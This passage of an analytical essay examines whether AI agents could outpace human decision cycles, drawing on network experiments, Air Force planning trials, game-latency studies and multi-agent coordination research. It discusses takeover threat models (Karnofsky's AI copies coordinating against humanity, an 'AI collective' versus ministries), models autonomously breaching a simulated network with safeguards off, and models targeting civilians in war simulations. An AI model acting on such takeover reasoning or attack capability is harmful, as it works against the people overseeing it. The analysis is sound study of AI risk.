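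The Institute expects Ukraine's advantage to last only until Russia finds an answer. This is the contest Boyd described, with cycles of months instead of minutes. Figures since then show a change of direction but no breakthrough. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) reports that Russia took about 140 square kilometers in October and lost 167. By the end of November, Jomini of the West judged in a weekly analysis, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas region had very likely run its course, but recorded no Ukrainian gains in the latest week.

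Ukraine's results improved for several reasons, including better planning, new long-range drones and Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network, and the Institute does not attribute the improvement to any one of them. The effect of speed is also hard to isolate in the other campaigns discussed here, because the army that acted faster usually also had better training, weapons or information.

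### Networks of five people

Experiments can separate these causes by giving similar groups the same task and changing only who may talk to whom. MIT psychologist Harold Leavitt published the best-known of these experiments in 1951. He seated groups of five men around a partitioned table. Each man had a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card. The men could communicate only by passing notes through slots, and Leavitt decided which slots were open. In the wheel pattern, four men could write only to the fifth. In the circle, each man could write to his two neighbors and nobody was in charge. Leavitt also tested a chain and a Y-shaped network. He ran five groups in each of the four patterns, for 15 rounds per group.

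In principle, the circle should have been faster than the wheel. If each man can send one note per step and pass on everything he knows, the wheel takes five steps. The four outer men report in the first, and the man in the center sends out the answer one note at a time in the next four. In the circle, notes can travel in both directions at once, and everyone can have all the information after three steps.

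| Network | Fewest steps | Notes needed at that speed | Average of each group's fastest correct round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 5 | 8 | About 32 seconds |
| Circle | 3 | 14 | About 50 seconds |

The real circles were slower because nobody had told their members who should write to whom, while members of the wheel had no choice. Circles also sent more notes and made more mistakes, although their members enjoyed the work more. But Leavitt found a clear difference in speed only in the fastest rounds, and the average times of the four patterns did not differ reliably.

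Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon checked this explanation in 1955. They gave groups of five a similar task and let them exchange messages between rounds about how to organize themselves. They compared wheels and circles with groups in which everyone could write to everyone. Most of the fully connected groups settled on a stable division of labor, but very few of the circles did. Groups that found an efficient arrangement worked about as fast as the wheels, even though their members were free to do otherwise. The restrictions therefore affected how hard it was to get organized much more than how fast the groups worked afterwards.

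Results also depend on the task. Lee Christie, Duncan Luce and Josiah Macy, also at MIT, had groups identify a marble that every member held. After several rounds with plain colors, the groups were given mottled marbles that had no obvious names. Errors rose sharply in both the wheels and the circles, but the circles worked out common names for the new colors and recovered, while the wheels kept making mistakes. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to Boyd's interest in adaptability.

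In 1964, Marvin Shaw reviewed the first decade or so of this research. He counted which kind of network had finished sooner in 36 comparisons. He classed tasks as simple if members only had to collect information, and as complex if they also had to work something out from it.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized network faster | 14 | 0 |
| Decentralized network faster | 4 | 18 |

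Shaw's explanation was that the person in the center becomes saturated. Collecting five symbols takes little effort, but with harder problems the center has to read, calculate and answer questions while the others wait. An officer who has to decide for each of 27 platoons has the same trouble. This supports Lind's claim that decentralized forces have faster loops, but only for work that would overload a headquarters. For simple, repeated work, the evidence favors centralized decisions.

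More recent experiments have used computers and larger groups. In one, which Michael Kearns, Siddharth Suri and Nick Montfort published in 2006, 38 people each controlled the color of one point in a network and had to choose a color that differed from their neighbors', with nobody in charge. The groups often succeeded, but their speed depended on the shape of the network. Showing everyone the whole network instead of only their neighbors sped up groups in ring-shaped networks but slowed down groups in networks with a few highly connected hubs. So a shared picture of the situation, which armies spend heavily to provide, doesn't always help people coordinate.

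### Edge teams and hierarchies

The U.S. Defense Department commissioned an experiment closer to military work. David Alberts and Richard Hayes had argued in *Power to the Edge* (2003) that armies should give information and authority to the people in contact with events, and called a force built this way an "edge organization". To test the idea, Alberts's research program developed ELICIT, an online game in which 17 players try to work out the who, what, where and when of an imaginary terrorist attack. Each player gets four of 68 short pieces of information, some of them irrelevant, and no player can solve the problem alone.

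In the hierarchy, a coordinator oversees four team leaders, who each have three members. Each team focuses on one of the four questions and sees only its own web page, while the coordinator sees all the pages. In the edge version, nobody is in charge, and everyone can read and post on every page.

The edge version takes much more work. If each of the 17 players reads the 64 pieces the others received, they do 1,088 readings in total, against 64 for a coordinator who reads everything alone. At 15 seconds a piece, that is about four and a half hours of work instead of 16 minutes. But the players read at the same time, so the edge team also needs 16 minutes. The extra work means that any of the 17 players could notice the answer, and none of them has to wait for the coordinator to pass it on.

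Military colleges and research institutes in several countries have run ELICIT. In *The Agility Advantage* (2011), Alberts combined such trials with computer simulations and concluded that no arrangement is best for every problem. A hierarchy does well enough when someone can divide the problem among teams in advance, while an edge organization can handle a wider range of problems, including ones that cut across the teams. Alberts had championed edge organizations, so his finding that they are not always best is more convincing than his praise for them.

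Even this wider range depends on the players' willingness to share. *If You Can't Trust, Stick to Hierarchy*, a 2012 paper by Edward Powley and Mark Nissen of the Naval Postgraduate School, describes research that used ELICIT to vary both structure and trust.

No group in Leavitt's experiments or ELICIT faced an opponent who was trying to confuse it. The experiments measure how quickly a group reaches an answer, so they cannot show what happens to an enemy who reaches it later.

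## How much of the decision cycle AI can speed up

The players in Leavitt's groups and in ELICIT all thought at human speed, so one group could beat another only by organizing itself better. AI agents may think much faster than the people they face. But they still have to wait for information to arrive and for their actions to take effect, so faster thinking shortens only part of the cycle.

### The case for a large advantage

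In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "speed superintelligence" to a system that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign to halt the development of superhuman AI, expect that machines could think thousands of times faster than people, because a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second while a transistor can switch billions of times.

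Switching speed is a poor guide to how fast today's AI systems work, because a large model performs a huge number of operations for every word it writes. A model can draft a report much faster than a person but be much slower to dodge a ball. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a future system as millions of copies of one model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

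Holden Karnofsky, a former grants director at a large philanthropic foundation, bases his argument on the number of AIs instead. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job arrives around 2036 and needs far more computing power to train than to run. He estimates that its developer could then use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the U.S. armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks so many agents could defeat humanity if they coordinated, even if none was smarter than a capable person.

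These estimates imply roughly the same total amount of thinking but different tempos. Three million copies at 100 times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 300 million at human speed. An agent that thinks 100 times faster than a human finishes a 30-minute chain of reasoning in 18 seconds. A hundred agents at human speed can examine a hundred plans in 30 minutes, but they cannot finish any one chain sooner if each step depends on the last.

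Much of what Karnofsky expects the agents to do would also happen at human speed. They would recruit human allies, rent property, build factories and wait for a good moment to act. His argument therefore doesn't depend on an advantage in speed, which also makes it weak evidence for one.

### Running costs and the pace of the physical world

Some critics doubt that anyone could afford so many copies. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model, at its most expensive setting, cost roughly $3,000 per reasoning puzzle. If the first human-level systems cost that much to run, a developer could deploy thousands of them but not hundreds of millions.

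Prices have fallen too quickly for running costs to be a lasting limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the price of one level of performance fell 500-fold in less than three years, and that the usual decline is about tenfold a year. At the usual rate, a $3,000 task would cost $3 after three years. The computing power available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of copies developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. Running costs matter most in the first year or two after a new ability appears, while only the most expensive models have it.

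In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because people and organizations adapt slowly and many skills require experience in the real world. A program that plays Go can practice against itself millions of times in a few days, but a self-driving car has to gain experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so its developers can expand its use only gradually.

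Slow adoption matters less in a conflict. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI delays its own gains, but agents working against it would not need it to adopt anything. The need for experience is harder to avoid, because agents cannot practice against a ministry a million times to learn how it reacts unless they have a very good simulation of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they expect it to be uneven. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, which depends on slow trials, and human decisions to speed up least. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would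 have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier.

Physical delays also slow both sides. They can shrink an AI collective's lead until it hardly matters, as the tanks' three-hour drive did for Blue's 10-minute staff, but the collective falls behind only if something delays the agents more than it delays people.

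### A 60-minute cycle, stage by stage

Suppose that a human team needs 60 minutes for one pass through the loop: 10 to observe, 15 to orient, 15 to decide and 20 to act. If stage i takes tᵢ minutes and becomes sᵢ times faster, the new cycle time is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + t₄/s₄

Agents that think 1,000 times faster cut orientation and decision from 30 minutes to 1.8 seconds. Observation and action still take 30 minutes, so the cycle only roughly halves, and even instant thinking could not bring it below 30 minutes.

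| What becomes faster | Observe | Orient and decide | Act | Whole cycle | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 min | 30 min | 20 min | 60 min | 1 |
| Thinking, 1,000 times | 10 min | 1.8 s | 20 min | 30 min | 2 |
| Thinking, and observing 100 times | 6 s | 1.8 s | 20 min | 20 min | 3 |
| Thinking, and observing and acting 100 times | 6 s | 1.8 s | 12 s | 20 s | About 180 |
| The same, with a person's 5-minute approval | 6 s | 5 min | 12 s | 5 min 20 s | 11 |

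The cycle speeds up most when its last slow stage becomes fast. In the 20-second cycle, thinking takes less than a tenth of the time, so making it ten times faster still would raise the overall speedup only from about 180 times to about 200 times. Amodei allows for this, saying that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the agents use, may limit them.

Observing is fast when the information is already in a computer, such as a market price or a server's records, and slow when someone has to walk to a hill and look. Some information doesn't exist yet, so an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than the officer at the supply depot would still have to wait an hour to see how each convoy did, unless it could predict the result.

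Military software supports different stages of the OODA loop. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates systems that collect and display battlefield data, which help with observing and orienting, from systems that suggest what to do, such as the Pentagon's Thunderforge project. A bad suggestion does more direct damage than a badly drawn map, so commanders have good reason to keep a person in charge of the decision.

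Drinkall also tested how language models run a country in a simulated crisis. Across 90 simulations, all three models targeted civilian objects in violation of the laws of war, at rates between 17% and 67%. Expected harm to civilians rose in the later turns of a crisis. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, are old, and their successors may choose better. But a commander who can't be sure of that will insist on approval, and if approval takes five minutes, a 180-fold speedup falls to 11-fold.

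Acting is the stage where AI's effect on speed varies the most. An agent can move money, change a program or send a message in seconds, but it depends on people, vehicles or robots to blow up a bridge. An AI collective's advantage should therefore be largest where both the information and the means of acting are digital.

### Air Force planning trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force measured the deciding stage in three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, most from private companies, built planning tools in a couple of weeks and compared the tools with military staff on the same problems.

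| Trial | Military staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | | About seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

In the second trial, participants had to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI was 400 times faster than humans, based on the average time per plan (0.8 seconds against 320). But a commander who asks for options waits for the whole set, which took AI 8 seconds and humans 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference.

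Accounts of the plans' quality differ. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of its plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

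Having to check AI plans removes much of the speed gain. One tool in DASH 2 gave valid answers 70% of the time. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check each of the tool's plans and continues until one is good. The officer has to check 1.4 plans on average, which takes almost three minutes. The staff needed about five minutes to write one plan. If their plans are wrong equally often and the officer checks them too, the tool delivers a usable plan three to four times faster than the staff, instead of 400 times faster.

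Generating more plans adds to the checking time if someone has to read them. Henley reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, which would take ten hours to check at two minutes each. An officer could have another program sort them, but would then depend on that program to notice when a plan uses the wrong sensor.

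The third trial used harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange radio signal. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, said the tools were up to 90% faster. A 90% cut in time is a tenfold speedup, far below the second trial's 400-fold. It also fits poorly with plans that took under a minute instead of 19, a speedup of more than 19-fold.

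Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered under stress but the best tools did not. However, the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts beforehand. People had therefore done some of the orientation before the timed exercise began.

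Staff who know the problem and have their usual data would probably do better than 48%. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations. The trial covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's planning framework lists between a problem and an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, making one of them instant would shorten the process by about 8%. Developers could build tools for the other steps, but for now the trials measure how fast software can write a plan, not how fast an air force can carry one out.

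### A simulated company network

Attacks on computer networks are close to the fully digital case, because an attacker can observe and act through software. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network's builders had followed good security practice and had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

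Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours for the test and its successor 15.4, with model costs of $429 and $168. The successor was nearly three times as fast at less than half the cost, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Fifteen hours is still far longer than the seconds Bostrom's fast mind would need, because the models had to try things, see what happened, and build or repair tools as they went.

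Thesis9 stresses in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its safeguards. With nobody defending the network, the models faced a situation that, in Boyd's terms, changed only when they changed it. They could take as long as they liked without their picture of the network going out of date, so the result shows great skill but is weak evidence about tempo.

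The length of a run would matter if someone were defending the network. A defender who checked once a day, at a time unrelated to the attack, would have a 64% chance of checking during a 15.4-hour run but only a 22% chance of checking during the fastest one. Hourly checks would give the defender at least five chances to notice even the fastest run. These figures don't account for whether the defender would recognize the intrusion or how quickly an organization could then respond.

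### What faster answers cost in quality

An agent that thinks longer usually chooses better. If the situation stays fixed while it thinks, as in an exam, only the quality of the choice matters. But if the situation keeps changing, a good choice can come too late, because conditions may be different by the time the action takes effect. Researchers have begun to measure this trade-off in games and simulated markets, where they can change an agent's speed while holding everything else constant.

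*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Smaller models answer faster but less well. Storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 also speeds up a model. The first reductions in bits lower accuracy only a little, but further reductions lower it a great deal.

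In the trading test, every agent saw the same second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from 5 August 2024 and started with $10,000. When an opportunity appeared, the simulated exchange gave better prices to the agents that answered sooner.

| Model size | Storage | Response time | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 801 ms | +23.1% |
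| 14 billion | 8 bits, a fifth of the layers in 4 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, two fifths in 4 | 623 ms | +12.9% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits, three fifths in 4 | 558 ms | 0% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.9% |

Speed helped the large model until compression damaged its judgment. The 7-billion-parameter model already had poor judgment, and a faster version of it lost more money. The 14-billion model at 623 milliseconds and the 7-billion model at 619 were almost equally fast, but the 14-billion model earned 13% while the 7-billion model lost 3%. The ranking of the models means more than the returns, because the test covered two shares on one day of unusually sharp price swings, and a 26% daily return is unrealistic in a real market.

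Speed helped more in the fighting game Street Fighter. Kang and colleagues set compressed versions of a 3-billion-parameter model against the 16-bit original, which took 349 milliseconds to respond. The version that responded in 222 milliseconds won 72.5% of its matches, and the 200-millisecond version won 80%. The win rate then fell to 62.5% at 192 milliseconds, 12.5% at 178, and zero at 153. Each pairing played 40 matches, so the difference between 72.5% and 80% is only three matches and could be chance, but the drop below 200 milliseconds is too large for that.

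Below 200 milliseconds, the model got worse and no longer gained anything from answering faster. A character in the game needs about 200 milliseconds to complete a move, so a faster answer has no effect until the previous move ends. Every contest has some limit like this, though it is much longer for a tank battalion than for a game character.

*Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt, 2026) reports a much more extreme comparison, between a tiny model trained on about two hours of one person playing the shooting game Doom and four general-purpose language models, one of which had 92,000 times as many parameters. The tiny model could choose an action in 31 milliseconds, and it killed 178 enemies in ten games. The large models took between 0.6 and 13 seconds over each decision and killed 13 enemies between them in 28 games.

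A repeat of the test checked how much of this was due to speed by allowing one decision every 571 milliseconds instead of every 114. The tiny model's kills fell to 10 in ten games, while the best of the large models, Gemini Flash Lite, got five. The tiny model's lead over Flash Lite shrank from 22-fold to twofold, which suggests that much of it came from making more decisions, like getting extra moves in chess.

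But Golchinfar and colleagues changed more than speed. All the models received each frame of the game as a grid of text characters, which ordinary language models read badly because they merge neighboring characters. The large models also had no memory of earlier frames and no tactical advice, while the tiny model had trained on exactly this scenario. None of the large models was among the best available in 2026. The experiment shows that a fast specialist beats a slow generalist at the specialist's own game, but it can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of specialization.

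### A fast actor with a slow teacher

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, isolated the effect of speed better by running the same games with the clock stopped and with the clock running. They built 180 tasks from six types of game, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scored progress from 0 to 100. When the clock is running, the game continues under the last command while the model decides. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model began deciding, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667. The snake was one square further on when it turned, and it hit an obstacle.

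With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model that reasons at length, did better in five of the six types than Jev, a model that only picks from a list of permitted actions. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds over each move and averaged 1.5 points, while Jev took half a second and averaged 13.5.

| Model | Average response time | Average score, clock running |
|---|---|---|
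| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.4 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 s | 12.2 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.5 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.6 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.6 s | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.7 s | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19 s | 1.5 |

The model with the best score is more than three times slower than the fastest one. Speed alone is not enough for a high score, since four other models with response times under a second scored below 5. Jev was less sensitive to the clock in one game, Bird. Pan and colleagues think this may be because a model can plan a series of wing flaps in advance instead of deciding on each one separately. Armies do the same when they agree on the hour of an attack beforehand.

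The researchers then tried to give the fast model the benefit of the slow model's thinking without making it wait. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, went back to saved moments in those games and tried other moves with the clock stopped. It then wrote short instructions telling Jev, for example, to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev practiced with a draft at full speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised the draft based on the results. The researchers adopted new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks, and they measured the final result on a third set.

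After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game and no help from the teacher during play. The gains depended on practice. In a single round, instructions that the teacher wrote from the failures alone left the score at 13.1, slightly below the original 13.5. Practice by the teacher alone brought it to 14.1 and practice by Jev alone to 13.1, but the two together brought it to 19.4. The versions did not all get the same amount of practice, which may explain part of the difference.

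This resembles Boyd's 1995 diagram, in which an arrow runs from orientation straight to action. The Corsair pilots who turned right without thinking had also done their slow thinking before the fight. For an AI collective, the choice between a fast agent and a thoughtful one is therefore less sharp than the paused and running scores suggest, because some agents can study the last encounter while others act in the current one. Copying a page of instructions to a thousand agents takes seconds, while an army needs months to retrain its junior leaders.

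Instructions also helped models that had not taken part in the practice. They raised StartLux 4B's average score from 12.2 to 25.1 and MiMo's from 6.0 to 7.3. StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse at two games, so instructions that suited one model did not always suit another. All these tests used the same six types of game, and the scores remained low. Jev's score of 24, for example, means it got about a quarter of the way to the researchers' targets.

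The method also needs a world that someone can stop, rewind and replay. A teacher can return repeatedly to the moment before a jump in Mario, but nobody can return to the moment before a real negotiation or attack, so the agents would have to practice in a simulation that may not resemble the real opponent. The opponent can also change its habits once it has seen the agents' habits. Pan and colleagues warn that a fast agent can repeat an error in its instructions many times before a person steps in. Simpson and colleagues feared the same of military command systems built mainly for speed. If a thousand agents followed the same page of instructions, they would repeat the error in a thousand places at once.

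## What coordination costs a team of AI agents in time

The 180-fold speedup in the 60-minute cycle is based on a single agent doing all the thinking. A collective could go even faster by dividing a task among members working at the same time. But almost every task has some steps that must be done in order, and the members also spend time sending messages, waiting for each other and fixing conflicts in their work.

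### The part that nobody can divide

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to write a long report. It spends 20 minutes planning the report and combining the finished sections, and 80 minutes writing the sections, which several agents could do at once. Four agents would finish the sections in 20 minutes and the whole report in 40, which is 2.5 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents would need 20.8 minutes, which is 4.8 times as fast. Planning and combining still take 20 minutes however many agents there are, so the speedup never reaches 5.

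Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument about processors in 1967. Amdahl's law gives the speedup S of n workers who can divide a share p of the work:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

The 60-minute cycle followed the same arithmetic, with physical delays as the part that stayed slow. Here the slow part is the steps that must wait for earlier ones, as tanks wait for engineers to clear a lane. The law describes the best case because it assumes that the workers never need to talk to each other. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to teams of AI agents but presents its formulas as rough guides that still need testing.

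### Teams of one to five agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on small programming teams in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Each team consisted of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The researchers gave each team 20 subtasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library, and varied how many subtasks depended on one another.

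| Type of task | Independent subtasks | Amdahl's limit with five agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 18 of 20 | 3.6 times as fast | 10 times |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Highly serial | 4 of 20 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

In the first experiment, the researchers told each agent in advance which subtasks to do. Teams gained the most speed on the parallel tasks, less on the mixed ones and almost none on the serial ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. On the parallel tasks, they were about 2.2 times as fast as one agent on average. The GPT and Gemini teams fell clearly short of Amdahl's limit, while the Claude teams came close to it.

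In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed who would do what. The typical team took about 14% longer than a single agent.

| Median across all runs | Researchers assigned the work | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time the slowest agent took in each round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

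Agents that chose their own tasks often got in each other's way. Two would edit the same file at once, and one would silently erase the other's changes. Some rewrote files a teammate had already finished, or started on a function before anyone had written the functions it relied on. They also sent more messages than teams with fixed assignments, and more often spent whole rounds talking without finishing anything. The number of messages also grew with team size.

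Fixed assignments also caused delays, because teammates could not take over a slow agent's work and everyone who depended on it had to wait. The slowest agent typically took 3.9 seconds longer than the average on mixed tasks, compared with 1.7 seconds on parallel ones. Agents that chose their own work could pick up what a slow teammate had left unfinished. But this shortened the typical wait by only about a second a round, which did not make up for the time lost to conflicts and communication.

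The comparison favors central assignment more than a real contest would. The researchers knew from the start which subtasks depended on which, and no agent spent time drawing up the assignments. In a real contest, a lead agent would have to work out the dependencies and assignments while the others waited, and an opponent could keep changing them. Stronger models have also come out since the study, and they may be better at avoiding interfering with each other's work.

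Teams also needed much more computing. On serial tasks with fixed assignments, they used 5.8 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

### Messages and shared files

Five agents form 10 pairs, and 16 agents form 120. If every pair has to exchange messages, the amount of communication grows roughly with the square of the team's size. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that when teams of coding agents coordinated by message, the tokens they used for coordination grew as the team's size raised to a power between 1.7 and 2.1. Doubling the team therefore multiplied those tokens by between 3.2 and 4.3.

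Shared files lowered the exponent to between 1.1 and 1.3, so doubling the team multiplied coordination time by only 2.2 to 2.5. Each agent marks its progress once in the file, as on a headquarters wall map, and the others look when they need to, so a new member does not have to write to everybody.

Requiring agents to coordinate through files did not help on every task. In one case, teams of 16 agents were already doing so before the rule, and every team succeeded with or without it. The rule raised the tokens used per run from 333,000 to 578,000 and more than tripled the number of times agents read a file.

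### Tasks that suit a team

Both of these studies measured coordination overhead. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether a team succeeds more often than one agent with the same amount of computing. They tested one agent and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all.

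| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | | 47% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Work alone, then pool their answers unchecked | 37% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | A coordinator divides the work and checks it | 46% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | All debate with one another | 48% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct discussion | 45% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

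On average, teams bring almost no benefit, but the effect varies widely by task. In financial analysis, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third studied its operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings.

The opposite happened in a planning test set in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent succeeded 57% of the time. Independent agents succeeded 17% of the time, a relative drop of 70%, and the best kind of team still had a relative drop of 39%. One task was to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, put the stone in place and make the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the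 third could have done everything.

Kim and colleagues used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work came from failures between agents. The factor of 17.2 for independent teams measures that extra work, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. Checking does keep errors from spreading, but it changed the final results much less than it changed the error factor, which dropped from 17.2 to 4.4.

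Kim and colleagues did not measure time, though their counts of turns give a hint. Three agents that debated with one another took 26.1 turns between them, or 8.7 each, while a single agent finished in 7.2. If every turn took equally long, the team would have been slower even if its members had never waited for one another. The curve that the researchers fitted to their averages is

Turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

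For ten agents it gives 157 turns, or about 16 each. That is an extrapolation from the averages of much smaller teams.

The equal computing budget is a fair test for a customer who pays for the computing, but it puts the team at a disadvantage on speed. Each member had only a share of the single agent's budget, and messages used up part of that share. A collective with enough computers could give every member as much computing as the single agent had.

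The best-supported finding is that teams add little where one agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents tended to make results worse. As models improve, one agent will be enough for more of the tasks that once seemed to need a team.

### A model trained to work as an organization

The agents in these experiments had not practiced working together on their tasks. To find out what such practice could do, Zarov, Course and colleagues at the company General Reasoning (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to act as an entire organization. One copy of the model, the chief executive, reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different job descriptions. All the copies share files and a message board, and each can read everything that a teammate has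 read or written. An agent receives messages only after it finishes its current step.

Every member of the team received the same reward, based on what the team had achieved when time ran out. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. Planning and messaging took time away from other work, so they raised the reward only if they helped the team get more done before the deadline. The researchers also penalized teams for hiring fewer specialists than they were allowed, so the model had little chance to learn that a smaller team might do better.

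The real duration of a run depends on how busy the computers are, so Zarov and colleagues calculated a "derived latency" from the record of each run. Each agent has a clock that advances one second for every 50 tokens the agent writes or 15,000 new tokens it reads, plus the time its tools take. If an agent receives a message from a teammate whose clock is ahead, its clock jumps forward to match. The team's time is the latest clock reading at the end of the run, which is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. This method ignores queues, so it describes a team with enough computers to run every member at full speed.

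At these rates, an agent takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token message but less than a tenth of a second to read it. Informing eight teammates therefore takes hardly longer than informing one. The longer delay comes if they think about the message, because agents think only as fast as they write.

The researchers compared the team with two alternatives that used similar amounts of computing. One was a single agent that had to keep thinking until it had written as many tokens as the whole team. It scored about the same as the team on average but took three times as long. The other was eight agents that each tried the whole task alone, after which another copy picked the best answer. This took 1.8 times as long as the team, because that copy had to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight.

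| Test | Alternative to the team | Its time | Team's time | Its score | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | One agent, thinking longer | 132 min | 48 min | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| Difficult software repairs | One agent, thinking longer | 187 min | 46 min | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Difficult software repairs | Eight separate attempts | 108 min | 46 min | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Command-line tasks | Eight separate attempts | 106 min | 32 min | 49.4% | 41.6% |
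| Searching for obscure facts | Eight separate attempts | 78 min | 29 min | 35.8% | 28.0% |

The team was much faster in all five comparisons but scored lower in four of them. Some of these gaps in score are small. The software repair set had only 51 tasks, so a difference of six percentage points is three tasks. The team scored higher on other tests, especially where it could divide up professional work such as research and document writing.

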